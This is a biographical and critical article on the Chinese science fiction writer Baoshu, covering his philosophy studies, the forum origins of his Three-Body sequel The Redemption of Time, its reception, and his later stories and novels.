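# Baoshu (宝树), from philosophy student to science fiction writer

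## Philosophy studies and the world of Chinese science fiction fans before 2010

Baoshu (宝树) is the pen name of Li Jun, a Chinese science fiction writer born in 1980 in Guangyuan, Sichuan. Most readers know him for a sequel to Liu Cixin's Three-Body trilogy that he wrote as a fan and put online in December 2010. Tor published it in English in 2019 as *The Redemption of Time*. According to the Berggruen Institute's *Baoshu*, a short note on a former fellow, he has written six novels and four collections of shorter work since 2010.

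Reference works print Baoshu's real name as both 李峻 and 李俊, usually with 李峻 first and 李俊 as the variant. Both are read Lǐ Jùn, so the romanized spelling doesn't show which is correct. *Writing the future of feelings* (Yang, 2025), an article for China Daily, gives only "Li Jun", as does Torrubia's *Baoshu*, a piece for the Spanish magazine Librújula that also gives him a second pseudonym, Isaiah. The variant may simply be a typing error, since 俊 is much more common than 峻 in men's names.

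### Peking University and Leuven

Baoshu grew up far from Sichuan, in Haiyan in the eastern province of Zhejiang. His parents, who worked in nuclear power construction, moved there when he was six, and he spent much of his childhood in the local libraries reading science fiction and popular science. He told the Global Times reporter Li (2026), in *How a 'Three-Body' fan became China’s award-winning sci-fi writer*, that he was already writing science fiction stories at primary school, though he calls them immature. He also wrote short stories after Peking University, and fan fiction about Liu Cixin's work before the sequel that made his name, as he recalls in Baoshu (2019), *The Redemption of Time and How Fanfiction Led to a Fourth Book*, a preface he signed in August 2015. The common account that he wrote no fiction until 2010 therefore can't be right.

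Baoshu took his first degree and a master's in the philosophy department of Peking University, then a second master's at the Katholieke Universiteit Leuven (KU Leuven) in Belgium. Tor Publishing Group's *Baoshu*, his American publisher's biography, uses the term "Master of Philosophy", which can mean a research degree in any subject, but he did study philosophy.

The dates of his studies are harder to establish. His preface, Li's profile and Tor's biography don't include the year of any of his degrees, the branch of philosophy he worked on or the topic of a thesis. By his own account, Baoshu was in graduate school in Belgium in November 2010, and according to Tor he became a full-time writer in 2012. A Chinese student who starts university at eighteen and goes straight on to a master's would normally finish at about twenty-five, which for someone born in 1980 means around 2005. According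 to biographical notes, he went to Belgium directly after graduating. He may therefore have started late, stayed longer in Beijing or spent several years in Leuven, but the published accounts don't show which.

The specific subject of his philosophy studies is unknown, so it would be rash to say much at this stage about how philosophy influenced his fiction. His novels and stories are better evidence of that than his degree.

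### The student forums and the pen name

Chinese students in the early 2000s did much of their talking on bulletin board systems, text-only message boards hosted by universities and run by students. Peking University had BDWM (short for Beida Weiming, after the campus lake), and neighbouring Tsinghua University had SMTH (Shuimu Tsinghua). Baoshu wrote on both under a number of usernames. He was a fan of Jin Yong, the pen name of the Hong Kong novelist Louis Cha, whose martial arts adventures almost every Chinese reader of his age knew, and he based several of the usernames on Cha's characters. Most of these fell out of use, but "Baoshu" remained in use and became fairly well known on the two boards.

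He told Li that he picked it casually more than two decades ago. Counted back from 2026, that means 2006 or earlier, which fits his student years.

The original Baoshu is a villain in *Fox Volant of the Snowy Mountain*, a short novel that Cha serialised in a Hong Kong newspaper in 1959. His name has a pious sound and means something like "precious tree". When a party of martial artists digs up a treasure chest and fights over it, Baoshu, a monk stronger than any of them, overpowers them all and makes them climb to a manor on a mountain peak to help its owner against an enemy. They spend the day there telling stories that expose one another's secrets. Cha ends the book in the middle of a duel and leaves readers to decide the outcome. The science fiction writer chose his username casually, so it is too little evidence to link this open ending to what he later did with another man's novel.

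### Science Fiction World and its prizes

Readers in China who wanted new science fiction in those years bought Science Fiction World (科幻世界), a monthly magazine from Chengdu. They usually discovered new authors through the stories it published, according to *1991—2006 年《科幻世界》科幻文学生产机制发展流变研究* (吕 and 方, 2025), a study of how the magazine found writers and funding.

The magazine had nearly closed. It started in 1979 as *Science Literature and Art* (科学文艺), during a short boom in the genre. A political campaign against "spiritual pollution" ended the boom in 1983, and the next year the State Council told periodicals to support themselves financially. The magazine's new head, Yang Xiao, kept it going by publishing children's books, including a series of bedtime stories that earned more than 800,000 yuan. In 1989 the editors tried the title *Strange Tales* (奇谈), which sold better but caused them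 considerable trouble. In 1991 they chose the present name from suggestions in readers' letters.

The magazine then grew very fast. It has never published exact annual print runs, but 吕 and 方 made rough estimates from yearbooks and trade statistics: 32,000 copies a month in 1993, 158,000 in 1995 and about 361,000 in 2000. Part of the last jump came from luck. The July 1999 issue carried both an article and a story on transplanting memories, and that summer candidates in the national university entrance examination had to write an essay on what would happen if memories could be transplanted. (*China* in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction gives the date as 1989, which must be a slip, since 1989 was the year of *Strange Tales*.) Baoshu, who was born in 1980, was eighteen or nineteen at the time.

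Sales then fell from this peak as readers turned to online games and free fiction on the web. By 2007 the magazine was selling around 170,000 copies a month, less than half as many as in 2000. *The Three-Body Problem* therefore came out in a magazine whose readership was still large by the standards of the genre anywhere, though its less committed readers had begun to leave.

Science Fiction World also runs the Galaxy Award (银河奖, *Yinhe*), the older of the two main Chinese prizes for science fiction. In the 1990s and early 2000s, the magazine announced the winners each April or May, choosing only from stories it had printed the year before. The editors called the prize the annual science fiction literature award until 1996, when they added "Galaxy" to the title, and the short form dates from 2001. 吕 and 方 see this as salesmanship, with a provincial magazine making its own competition sound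 national. They also concede that almost nobody else in China was printing science fiction for adults, so the best work in the magazine was more or less the best in the country. Several of the leading writers of the period, including Liu Cixin, made their reputations partly through the award. The organisers presented the thirty-seventh round in Zigong, Sichuan, in autumn 2026.

The Chinese Nebula Award (华语科幻星云奖) is younger, dating from 2010, and covers science fiction written in Chinese from any magazine or publisher. Its short name, *Xingyun*, is the Chinese word for a nebula, but the prize is unrelated to the American Nebula Award. Foreign-language journalism about Baoshu confuses the two Chinese prizes. Li describes the Galaxy Award as China's equivalent of the Nebulas, while Torrubia uses much the same phrase for a prize Baoshu won in 2014, which was the Xingyun.

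### The magnets

Liu Cixin was a computer engineer at a power station. He took up writing, according to 吕 and 方, because he had lost a month's wages at cards and needed a hobby that cost nothing. In 1994 he sent Science Fiction World a novel of some 300,000 characters, far longer than anything it could print. The magazine mainly published short and medium-length fiction, so Liu wrote shorter works. His first stories appeared there in June 1999, and more followed every year until 2006.

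Baoshu became what he calls a loyal fan of Liu Cixin at the beginning of the century, when Liu was just starting to become known. Liu's most devoted readers called themselves *cítiě*, "magnets", a pun on the ordinary word 磁铁. The pun replaces the first character with 慈, which is pronounced the same and comes from Liu's given name, and keeps 铁, "iron", which can also mean a die-hard supporter. These fans argued about his stories on internet forums, and when a new one came out, they spread the news and hurried to buy the issue.

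In 2006 the magazine serialised *The Three-Body Problem*. It had not serialised a full-length novel on this scale before and, in the judgement of 吕 and 方, never managed to do so again. Baoshu remembers devouring each instalment and longing for the next. The book edition followed at the beginning of 2008, and the second volume, *The Dark Forest*, about six months later. Neither had much effect beyond science fiction readers. Baoshu describes the Three-Body world of those years, before the trilogy became famous and gained an American Hugo Award and television versions, as "a relatively obscure playground".

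Fans then waited two and a half years for the third volume. They guessed at its plot, and some passed round what they said were leaks from Liu's unfinished draft. All the leaks were hoaxes, and none matched the published book. Baoshu still writes about them with affection, and he later worked some of their keywords into his own sequel as a sort of memorial, though he doubts that many readers still recognise them.

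This seems more useful for understanding him than his degrees. For more than two years before he began his sequel, the people he talked to online had been inventing continuations of Liu's story, partly as a game and partly in the hope that one of them was real. Writing another was ordinary among them. When the third volume, *Death's End*, went on sale in China in November 2010, he was in Belgium and could not buy it.

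### The trilogy in outline

Liu has always regarded the trilogy as popular fiction. In *《三体》发表20年，人民日报对话刘慈欣* (陈, 2026), an interview for the novel's twentieth anniversary, he said that his first aim was to write a story that would shake the reader, and that he included the darker ideas to hold an audience. He would now hesitate over them because so many people take them for real laws of how civilisations behave in the universe.

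The story starts in the Cultural Revolution, the political upheaval of 1966 to 1976, and runs to the end of the universe. A Chinese astrophysicist who has lost all faith in humanity answers a signal from space, which reveals Earth's location to the Trisolarans, whose planet moves among three suns and suffers unpredictable catastrophes. They send an invasion fleet that needs about four centuries to arrive. In the second book, humans realise that the cosmos is a "dark forest", where no civilisation can be sure of another's intentions, so each one hides and destroys any neighbour it detects. Humans then hold the Trisolarans off for some decades by threatening to broadcast their position. *Death's End* goes back to the first years of the crisis and to Cheng Xin, a young aerospace engineer. Her old classmate Yun Tianming, who secretly loves her, is dying of cancer and has chosen euthanasia. Cheng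 Xin's agency wants a spy among the Trisolarans, but its probe can carry almost no weight, so it freezes Yun's brain and sends only that. Unexpectedly, the fleet picks it up. Much later, Cheng Xin becomes responsible for carrying out the broadcast threat, but when the Trisolarans attack, she can't bring herself to do it. A human warship makes the broadcast instead, and unknown aliens destroy the Trisolarans' planet. Yun, who has a body again, is allowed one supervised conversation with Cheng Xin, and hides what he has learned in three fairy tales that humans only partly decode. Another civilisation then flattens the solar system into two dimensions. Cheng Xin escapes at the speed of light with her friend 艾 AA (the English edition keeps the Chinese character for the surname, Ai) to a distant star that Yun once anonymously bought for her. They land on its habitable world, Planet Blue. Yun arrives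 while Cheng Xin is away on a neighbouring planet, and before she can get back, a region of slowed light traps her ship in orbit while some eighteen million years pass on the ground. By then Yun and AA have lived out their lives together and left her a message carved in rock. Yun has also left her a tiny artificial universe, where she and her companion Guan Yifan can shelter from the death of the large one.

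Liu tells nearly all of this from Cheng Xin's side. He says almost nothing about what the Trisolarans did with Yun during his centuries among them, or what Yun did for them. He also says little about Yun and AA's life together on Planet Blue beyond the words on the rock. Baoshu began his sequel there, with the two of them talking.

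## How a fan sequel became The Redemption of Time

Baoshu seriously considered flying home from Belgium just to buy *Death's End*. Instead, his friend Gao Xiang photographed every page in China and emailed him the pictures. After reading them, he joined the arguments online, but the trilogy was over and fans were drifting away from it, however much they posted. He decided to write separate stories for a few of the characters. Two days later he posted a conversation between Yun Tianming and AA under the title *Three-Body X*, where the X meant "uncertain", not ten.

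By his own account this was barely a week after *Death's End* came out, and he finished the novel three weeks later, before Christmas 2010. Yang (2021), in *A Space for Resistance and Reinvention*, a master's thesis on Chinese science fiction fandom, dates the first instalment to 5 December. Baoshu posted it on Shuimu Tsinghua, where he was already known, and on the Liu Cixin forum of Baidu Tieba, a large collection of message boards. Yang also mentions seventeen days, apparently as the time Baoshu needed to finish Liu's trilogy. The figure probably refers to the writing, since seventeen days from 5 December is 22 December, just before Christmas. The text came to about 100,000 Chinese characters, so he wrote five or six thousand a day.

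Baoshu told China Daily, in *Nation set to become the brightest sci-fi star*, that there were only a few dozen people on the bulletin board, though he could feel the number growing. In his preface, he remembers that the finished novel was in every corner of the Chinese web and was discussed almost as much as *Death's End* itself. Both accounts may be true if they describe different weeks, but they are hard to check because the original pages are gone.

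All this concerns the online text of December 2010. The printed book, *Three-Body X: Aeon of Contemplation* (三体X·观想之宙), was published in June 2011, according to *科幻 IP《三体》全品类图书开发观察* (曹, 2024), a survey of the Three-Body books on sale in China. Short biographies often conflate the two.

### Liu Cixin's permission

Yao Haijun, executive editor of Science Fiction World and a good friend of Liu's, offered to print the sequel. He is nicknamed "the Chinese Campbell", after John W. Campbell, the American magazine editor who developed Isaac Asimov and Robert Heinlein. Yao had started as a fan himself. Yang recounts that in 1988 Yao, then a young worker in Yichun, in the far northeast, wrote to the magazine proposing a science fiction fan club. Readers sent him letters and donations, and he printed the first issue of a fan journal.

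The Verge, in a 2018 article on how the fan sequel became an official book, reported that Chongqing Press, the trilogy's publisher, approached Baoshu. The two versions are compatible, because Yao planned the Three-Body books that Chongqing published, so an offer from him was in practice an offer from the press.

Baoshu hadn't thought much about copyright when he was posting on a forum. Now he had to, because the characters and the world belonged to Liu. He asked Liu, who gave permission, and sent him a copy as soon as the book was printed. Some years later, when the two had become friends, Liu told him that he had enjoyed the book and had even voted for it at Chinese science fiction awards, though it didn't win.

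That is Baoshu's memory of a private conversation, and Liu has sounded less happy in public. Yang quotes him telling the newspaper Nanfang Daily that Yun Tianming's story was the most important thread he had left unfinished. He had planned another novel about it, but "the road is blocked so I cannot go further". Yang takes this as evidence that Liu dislikes fan fiction. But it seems quite possible to like a young writer's book, vote for it and still regret losing the chance to write one's own.

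### Authorised, but not canon

The book is unofficial because nobody commissioned it. Baoshu wrote it as a fan for other fans and asked for permission afterwards. It is also authorised, because Liu agreed to its publication. Reactor, an online science fiction magazine, accurately called it "an authorized piece of fan fiction" in 2020. Liu's permission does not by itself make the book canon, meaning part of what really happened in the fictional world. He could let Baoshu sell a story about Yun without agreeing that Yun's life went that way.

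Baoshu does not claim that the book is canon. He calls it a "paraquel" because it fills gaps in the trilogy as well as continuing it, and he regards it as one of countless ways the story could have developed. He finds it reasonable for fans to reject it as incompatible with their own idea of the trilogy, or to enjoy it without counting it as part of that world. Booksellers have been less careful to distinguish it from the trilogy. Chongqing sold it together with Liu's novels, and Subterranean Press, on its sales page for a later collectors' edition, calls it "an authorized addition to the original series", which a buyer could easily take to mean a fourth volume.

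### What happened to Yun Tianming

The first part of the novel is Yun's account of his captivity, told to AA on Planet Blue. The Trisolarans can't lie to one another because their thoughts are visible, yet in *Death's End*, the third volume, they deceive humanity for decades. Baoshu explains this by having them study Yun's brain to learn how deception works. They then build a computing system that allows them to lie, which nearly ruins their economy.

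Yun refuses to cooperate, so they torture him in simulated worlds. Some of these dreams seem to last thousands of years, and he fills the time by inventing fairy tales, as he used to with a girl he knew in childhood. (AA turns out to be her clone.) After a suicide attempt he realises that he is in a simulation and agrees to help.

He then tries to double-cross his captors. While humans hold the Trisolarans off with the broadcast threat, he advises them to send Earth false scientific results to stall human research. But he chooses errors that a physicist could expose from theory alone, and anyone who caught one would know that the Trisolarans had learned to lie. He also creates art for the cultural exchange between the two worlds and designs the humanlike robot Sophon. He hides warnings in this work too, but nobody on Earth notices any of these warnings.

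Yun does the most damage by saving Cheng Xin. In *Death's End*, Thomas Wade, a ruthless intelligence chief, tries to murder her so that he can take charge of the broadcast threat, and fails. In Baoshu's version, the attempt fails because Yun has had the Trisolarans tamper with Wade's eyesight. Wade would have been far more likely than Cheng Xin to carry out the threat, so by saving the woman he loves, Yun has thrown away humanity's best chance.

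Most of this is clever and fits, though it also makes one man the hidden cause of a great deal. Ecos de Asia's 2018 review of the Spanish edition, *La redención del tiempo*, found the result coherent but noted that Baoshu has to reinterpret events Liu had already described, and sometimes forces new information into them.

### The Master and the Lurker

In Liu's trilogy, the universe once had ten dimensions and has been losing them because civilisations destroy dimensions as a weapon. Baoshu traces all these wars to a single conflict. His original universe is a timeless living being called the Master. A passage that readers have posted on Goodreads describes the Master as the sum of infinitely many minds, which share their awareness but keep separate wills. The Lurker rebels and destroys spatial dimensions to create time.

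The Master wants to restore the timeless ten-dimensional universe, while the Lurker wants to keep eliminating spatial dimensions until only time remains. Their conflict applies Liu's dark forest idea to gods. SF in Translation's *The Redemption of Time by Baoshu* (2019) describes them as a mother and her rebellious son, each trying to trick the other into revealing its location.

The Master's emissary, the Spirit, recruits Yun for the war. Sixty years after Yun arrives on Planet Blue, AA has died of old age. He buries her and kills himself, then discovers that the Spirit has made him immortal. Sophon explains the war to him in the small artificial universe he had given Cheng Xin. He then travels through the larger universe destroying the Lurker's helpers. One of them is the civilisation that flattened the solar system, and he destroys its home. Helena, who appears at the fall of Constantinople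 in the prologue of *Death's End*, sacrifices herself to stop the Lurker.

Baoshu draws some of this material from physics and some from myth. Superstring theory also has ten dimensions, but one of them is time, so Baoshu's ten dimensions of pure space are his own invention. Yang traces the collapse of dimensions to Laozi's saying that the Tao begat one, one begat two, two begat three and three begat all things, although Baoshu's numbers go down rather than up.

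The book's philosophical ideas are about time. One is whether a perfect existence without time would be worth having. The Master's universe has no dark forest, since no mind in it can hide from another, but it is hard to see how anything could happen there. Another idea is repetition. The Spirit intends to wind everything back to zero, after which a second Big Bang would produce exactly the same history, and Yun wonders what the point would be. Nietzsche asked whether a person could bear to live the same life over and over, as a test of how they felt about that life. Yun's question is more practical, because he is being asked to help cause the repetition. The dreams in the first part also raise the question of how far time depends on the mind that experiences it. Mingwei Song, who studies Chinese science fiction at Wellesley College, told The Verge that Baoshu's interest in "what time does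 to consciousness" was a major strength of the book, which he also found more playful than the trilogy.

### Yun becomes Liu Cixin

At the end of *Death's End*, the universe can collapse and begin again properly only if the matter taken into small artificial universes goes back to the large one. Cheng Xin returns nearly all of hers but leaves five kilograms behind, and Liu doesn't reveal whether this makes a difference.

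In Baoshu's novel, the next universe resembles the old one with some changes. The Trisolaran system's suns are now stable, and its inhabitants are completely different. The Chinese base that made first contact in the old universe closes without result, and Cheng Xin is a boy. Sophon visits the reborn Yun in his Beijing flat and asks him to tell the new universe what happened in the last one. His name in this life is Liu Cixin, and he starts by writing the title, *The Three-Body Problem*.

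The ending is about as high a compliment as a fan could give his favourite author. It also turns the whole trilogy into a true record of a universe that no longer exists, written down by a character from Baoshu's book. That is bold for someone who makes no claim to canon, though it is plainly also a joke.

### Into English

About four years after the Chinese edition, China Educational Publications Import & Export Corporation decided to bring the book to English readers once the whole trilogy was available in English. Baoshu wrote his preface for the English edition in August 2015, the month *The Three-Body Problem* won the Hugo Award. The last volume of the trilogy appeared in English in 2016, and Tor announced Baoshu's novel through The Verge in October 2018.

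Ken Liu, an American science fiction writer who had translated the first and third volumes of the trilogy, translated the novel into English. Tor published *The Redemption of Time* on 16 July 2019. A Spanish translation was already out by December 2018, when Ecos de Asia reviewed it. VIAF's library catalogue record *Baoshu, 1980-* also lists German, French and Polish versions.

### Reviews and readers' objections

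Nearly every English-language reviewer warned against reading the book without knowing the trilogy. The Kirkus Reviews critic found the opening confusing and thought the book assumed too much knowledge, but admired how powerfully Baoshu wrote about difficult concepts. The critic called his central idea, that the collapse of dimensions explains how the universe evolved, "an absolute stunner".

Michael A. Morrison made the most useful criticism in his World Literature Today review of *The Redemption of Time*, writing, "Much is told; little is shown." The first third is two people discussing events from another novel, and most of the second part is a robot explaining a war. Morrison thought this a shame because the book is full of spectacle and has an even larger scope than Liu's. He recommended reading it as a series of dialogues. Splice Today's *Time Hits* (2019) also compares its form to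 a philosophical dialogue.

The complaint is fair, but the talk also reflects how the book began. Baoshu wrote the first instalment as a dialogue for people who had finished *Death's End* days earlier and needed no explanations. English readers came to the book up to three years after the last volume, and many had presumably forgotten who Thomas Wade was.

James Kidd gave the book 3.5 out of 5 in the South China Morning Post. The harshest review was Publishers Weekly's *The Redemption of Time* (2019), whose reviewer found the writing ponderous, the revelation that the Trisolarans are the size of a grain of rice anticlimactic, and the last twist "gimmicky rather than clever". Splice Today's critic predicted that twist.

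Chinese readers have rated the book noticeably lower than the trilogy. In May 2024 it scored 7.0 out of 10 on Douban, the main Chinese site for readers' reviews, against 8.9, 9.3 and 9.2 for the first editions of Liu's three volumes. 曹 records that 15.7% of its ratings were five stars, while the lowest share among those three editions was 62.4%.

Chinese fans argued over whether the book was canon, and some objected to its sexual content, including a reference to a Japanese pornographic actress that Ken Liu kept in his translation. A reader on the book site Hardcover gave the English edition two stars, partly because Baoshu describes Sophon as modelled on a real porn star. The reader thought he had taken the trilogy's doubtful treatment of women much further. Yang makes a similar criticism in more detail. AA listens to Yun's story naked and has sex with him several times to calm him down,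 and Sophon is naked when he first meets her in the small universe because he hasn't set her to wear clothes. Forum readers joked that the X stood for this sort of content, and in his postscript Baoshu more or less gave in to them. Yang links the content to the mostly male readership of the early forums, which seems right, although it hardly excuses the scenes.

### Luck and timing

Baoshu thinks the book got far more attention than its quality deserved because it came out exactly when tens of thousands of people wanted more of the story. Other fans posted sequels a few months later, while enthusiasm for the trilogy was still spreading, but by then the opportunity had gone.

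The sales of *Death's End* support him. Liu had guessed that it would sell fewer copies than *The Dark Forest*, but the first printing of 40,000 was far too small. Online shops sold out little more than an hour after listing it, and sales passed 100,000 within two weeks. Yao apologised to fans on the social network Weibo for underestimating demand. Baoshu was posting new chapters during this rush.

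The later fan novels are weaker evidence than they look. Amazing Stories (2015) listed three others and called Baoshu's the most prominent, but by then his had been in print for four years, with Liu's permission and his publisher's backing. One later attempt, a novel about the starship civilisations after the trilogy, ran on the fiction site Qidian from January to March 2015. According to Yang, it stopped because online censorship had blocked the author's account, so we can learn little about timing from its failure.

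In 2014 a fan began releasing *My Three-Body*, a homemade animation, on the video site Bilibili. By May 2024 its first series had about 54 million views and its third about 130 million. The animation reached a different and much larger audience than a novel would, but its popularity shows that people still wanted fan versions of the trilogy years after December 2010.

*Three-Body X* was still selling in 2024, when a 2016 reissue ranked fourth among Three-Body titles at the online bookshop Dangdang, and a lucky week can't explain that either. 曹 suggests that the book benefited from being the first spin-off, filling gaps that readers cared about and Baoshu's later reputation. Timing probably got him noticed, and through Yao it got him into print. After that he had advantages that no other fan novelist had, including a place on the shelf beside Liu's books.

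## The original novels and stories

After *Three-Body X*, Baoshu published a collection of stories in 2012 and *Ruins of Time* (时间之墟) in 2013, his first novel set in a world of his own. In the novel, the whole world is stuck repeating 11 October 2012. University student Han Fang and a mysterious girl he meets have to find a way out for everyone.

*Ruins of Time* traps the entire world in a single repeating day, whereas most time-loop stories trap one person. In the American film *Groundhog Day* (1993), a weatherman relives a day that everybody around him lives for the first time, so the plot is about what he makes of himself. Baoshu's novel is closer to a story about the apocalypse. The cities are still standing, but people lose the future and any project that takes longer than a day. Chinese science fiction writers had seldom tried this Western kind of end-of-the-world story. The novel won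 Baoshu a Chinese Nebula Award in 2014.

He used a smaller loop in "The King of Time" (时间之王). He outlined its plot in a May 2025 talk at UCCA, a contemporary art centre in Beijing, and UCCA published an account of the event. A man falls into a coma after an accident. Scientists try to wake him with electric shocks, but the shocks leave him between sleep and waking, and he believes he has travelled into his own past. He keeps trying to change what happened, but each change eventually vanishes and the old course of events starts over. A childhood friend who exists only in his memory finally tries to wake him.

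### History in reverse

Baoshu's most ambitious story about time is the novella "What Has Passed Shall in Kinder Light Appear". Its Chinese title, 大时代, means "the great era". The narrator, Xie Baosheng, ages normally, but public events happen around him in reverse order. He sees the 2008 Beijing Olympics early in life, then lives through the Tiananmen protests of 1989, the Cultural Revolution, the famine years and the Japanese occupation. Abroad, the Soviet Union forms and Germany splits. China declines from a superpower in his youth to a poor, unstable country in his old age.

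People in the story still talk, fall in love and grow old in the usual direction, and causes still come before effects. Only the order of large events has changed, so Baoshu has to find new reasons for each of them. For example, his politicians have to bring the Soviet Union together at the point where real ones let it fall apart. The reader also knows roughly what will happen next, while Xie doesn't. When a character hopes for better times, anyone who has studied Chinese history can work out which disaster is coming.

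The English title is from the last line of a short poem by Pushkin that many Chinese children learn at school. Pushkin consoles someone disappointed by life by saying that everything passes, and that what has passed will be dear. The 2020 Russian version restores his line as the title. Author Wars' *大時代* lists this version along with German and Spanish ones. Pushkin's consolation is literally true for Xie but doesn't help, because the past really was better.

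Ken Liu's translation appeared in The Magazine of Fantasy & Science Fiction in March/April 2015. Two American anthologies of the year's best novellas reprinted it in 2016, according to Author Wars' *What Has Passed Shall in Kinder Light Appear*, and Liu included it in *Broken Stars* (2019), his collection of work by fourteen Chinese writers.

### Why the Chinese text stayed online

The novella has circulated in Chinese only unofficially, on the internet. Alter (2019), in *Why Is Chinese Sci-Fi Everywhere Now?*, a New York Times Magazine profile of Ken Liu, reported that it had never been printed in China and that Liu's English version was then the only official edition.

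The usual explanation is that its content is too sensitive. No public record seems to exist of a censor banning it or a publisher turning it down, so this is an inference, but a strong one. The more likely obstacle is the protests of 1989, which the narrator lives through and which Chinese publishers avoid as a subject. The Cultural Revolution alone would probably not have kept it out of print, since Liu Cixin published scenes of Red Guards killing a physicist in *The Three-Body Problem*.

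Other writers in this position found ways around the problem. Liu Cixin's publisher feared that censors would object if his novel began with the Cultural Revolution, so those scenes went into the middle, where they were less conspicuous. Ma Boyong wrote a story about a state that allows its citizens only a list of approved words, and he set it in an alternative New York. For the English version, he and Ken Liu moved it to "the Capital of the State". Neither method seems likely to have worked for Baoshu, whose plot consists of real events in a fixed order. If he had left one out or moved it abroad, readers would have noticed immediately.

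The reversal itself may have been a difficulty. In *Time Travel, Alternate History, and Chronopolitics*, Welin argues that some Chinese time-travel stories challenge the dominant picture of the nation's history as a single line leading towards a goal. He analyses two stories, Baoshu's "Watching the Boat at the South Lake Together" and one by Han Song. The argument also suits the novella, which literally reverses that line by having China move backwards through its history.

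Baoshu clearly saw the political reading coming. Xie, himself "a rising star of science fiction", mentions critics who think his work contains metaphors attacking the Communist Party. The joke is also quite a good defence, because Baoshu acknowledges the accusation but attributes it to people the reader is unlikely to admire, though it doesn't show whether Baoshu thinks the critics are wrong.

Alter asked Ken Liu whether publishing the novella in English had been risky for its author. Liu paused and said only that he was glad he could bring it out. He worries generally about the safety of the writers he translates and avoids explaining their politics for them, so his reticence isn't evidence of any particular threat. The publication doesn't seem to have damaged Baoshu's career. Baoshu now sits on the science fiction committee of the China Writers Association, the official writers' body.

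### Other people's senses

Baoshu has written two stories about machines that let people feel what someone else feels. The first, "Everybody Loves Charles", appeared in Science Fiction World in September 2014, and Ken Liu's translation appeared in the American online magazine Clarkesworld in January 2016. In the story, a brain implant called livecast lets an audience share everything a celebrity experiences. The most popular livecaster is Charles Mann, an American who races spaceships, writes books and chases women. Takumi Naoto, a Japanese programmer, spends eight hours a day as Charles. Charles broadcasts for free, but the connection costs money, and Naoto works only to pay for it. In *Clarkesworld #112, January 2016*, a review for Tangent Online, Hallett describes how both men must face the consequences of their choices once Charles meets his soul mate.

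In *"Everybody Loves Charles" by Bao Shu*, a recommendation on the blog Fantastic Reviews, Aaron (2016) praised Baoshu's detailed explanation of livecasting as both a technology and a social habit. He also enjoyed Charles's lack of self-awareness, as when he earnestly lectures his audience, who have given up their own lives to be him, on being true to themselves.

Aaron liked the second half less. In it, livecast's creators turn out to want to control everyone and eliminate individuality, which he found melodramatic. He didn't believe many people were trying to do this, though he wondered whether he would believe it if he lived in China. Connecting the story to China may be reading too much into it, since the villains are in the entertainment business, the star is American and the fan is Japanese. Ma's New York shows that a foreign setting can be a disguise, but there's no sign that Baoshu's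 is one.

The second story, "Tasting the Future Delicacy Three Times" (美食三品), avoids the problem by leaving out the conspiracy. It was first published in the Chinese anthology series Galaxy's Edge and was later a finalist for the Hugo Award. China Daily's *Bao Shu nominated for Best Short Story of Hugo Awards 2024* (2024) reported that August on a new collection named after the story. Xueting C. Ni's translation was published in the journal SFRA Review in 2025 as *Three Tastings of the Delicacy*. The story has three parts, matching the character 品 ("to taste") in its title, which is made up of three copies of 口 ("mouth").

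In the first part, a tycoon who has eaten everything pays a million yuan for a private dinner and finds a helmet under the golden dish cover. It transmits the sensations of strangers eating at that moment, at seven levels of pleasure. Level four is a perfect cabbage in broth. Level six is plain water, drunk by somebody nearly dead of thirst who has just found an oasis in the Taklamakan Desert. The host has forbidden level seven as too dangerous, but the tycoon tries it anyway and tastes roast meat better than anything he has known. The signal came from a war zone where people have been starving for months. He starts to wonder what they could have left to eat, and vomits.

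Some years later, ordinary restaurants sell the sensations as a side order. A customer chews a 40-yuan steak while an attractive professional eater, appearing as a hologram, eats a superb one and transmits the taste for another 35 yuan. A young man infatuated with one of these eaters, Number 88, notices her repeating an expression. He finds an exactly matching sequence in his 270 recordings of her and concludes that the company has secretly learned to store tastes and is selling old ones as live. He is right about the pictures, because Number 88 was a computer-generated disguise, but the taste was live. It came from dogs and pigs, whose senses of taste and smell are sharper than a human's.

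The scandal wrecks the industry only briefly. Customers have got used to animal sensations, and they reason that people who eat animals may as well consume their experiences. In the third part, the company releases the sensations of a Nile crocodile before finishing safety tests, because competitors are about to do the same. Millions of people experience its kill. For three days most of them can't eat, and then they begin to live like crocodiles, gorging themselves and lying motionless for hours with empty minds. The tycoon and the young man are among them, and both are quite content.

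The company in this story abolishes several million individuals by accident while trying to save on wages and beat its rivals to market. This is more believable and funnier than the plot in "Everybody Loves Charles". The middle part, in which a loyal customer worries about his e-wallet, is a good example of what Baoshu, in his interview with Li, called "science fiction realism", meaning stories about the effects of technology on ordinary life and feelings.

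The novelist Sue Burke (2024), in *My Hugo Award votes for Best Short Story*, ranked it first of the finalists for its originality. She noted that Baoshu takes one idea to its logical extreme three times, so the reader knows it will end badly and wonders only how badly. The Frumious Consortium's *Hugo Awards 2024* (2024) also names it the favorite, though the reviewer's copy came with a rather acerbic author's note about the translation, which had made her expect trouble.

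### The Sky of Kukulkan

Baoshu's latest novel, *The Sky of Kukulkan* (羽蛇的天空, 2026), is set at the end of the Maya Classic period, around the ninth century, when the great cities of the southern lowlands were collapsing. Kukulkan is a Maya name for the feathered serpent god. Fourteen Firebird, a prince who has lost his kingdom, enters the enemy's observatory under a false identity. He believes the astronomers there have a secret art that can decide wars, and he wants it to win his country back. A priestess, Nine Hawk-Eye, helps him, and he gradually learns the truth about the movements of the stars, strange events on the sun and the legend of the serpent.

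NetEase's *茅奖新人奖得主宝树推新作《羽蛇的天空》* (2026), a Beijing Youth Daily report, traces the book back to the 1990s, when Baoshu first read about the Maya and the Mexican city of Teotihuacan. He studied the subject more systematically in Europe. The report says he went there to study in 2012, but he was in Belgium by November 2010, so 2012 can't be when his stay began. He may still have been a student there that year.

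The plot came from a 2014 scientific study of an astronomical event in AD 773. This was presumably the burst of radiation that caused a sudden jump in radioactive carbon in tree rings of the mid-770s. Researchers usually attribute the burst to the sun. Baoshu first turned the idea into a novella, 天象祭司 (roughly "The Priest of Celestial Signs"), which appeared in Galaxy's Edge in 2019. He then expanded it into a novel about four times as long, which he finished at the end of 2024. New Star Press published the novel with ten illustrations and a map of the Maya city-states, and Beijing Youth Daily calls it the first Chinese science fiction novel about the Maya.

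Baoshu told Li that he sees Maya civilisation as "a microcosm of humanity itself", in which people explore the universe while greed and hostility keep them fighting. *中国科幻的下一章*, a Xinhua report (Lu, Yin and Xu, 2026), describes a group of astronomers who continue their research through war and upheaval. In it, Baoshu stresses the nobler side of humanity, remarking that curiosity about the universe is common to East and West, ancient and modern. This makes the novel sound more high-minded than its plot. The hero goes to the observatory for a weapon and becomes interested in the truth later. A conflict between those two motives seems a better basis for a novel than scientists who were devoted to knowledge all along.

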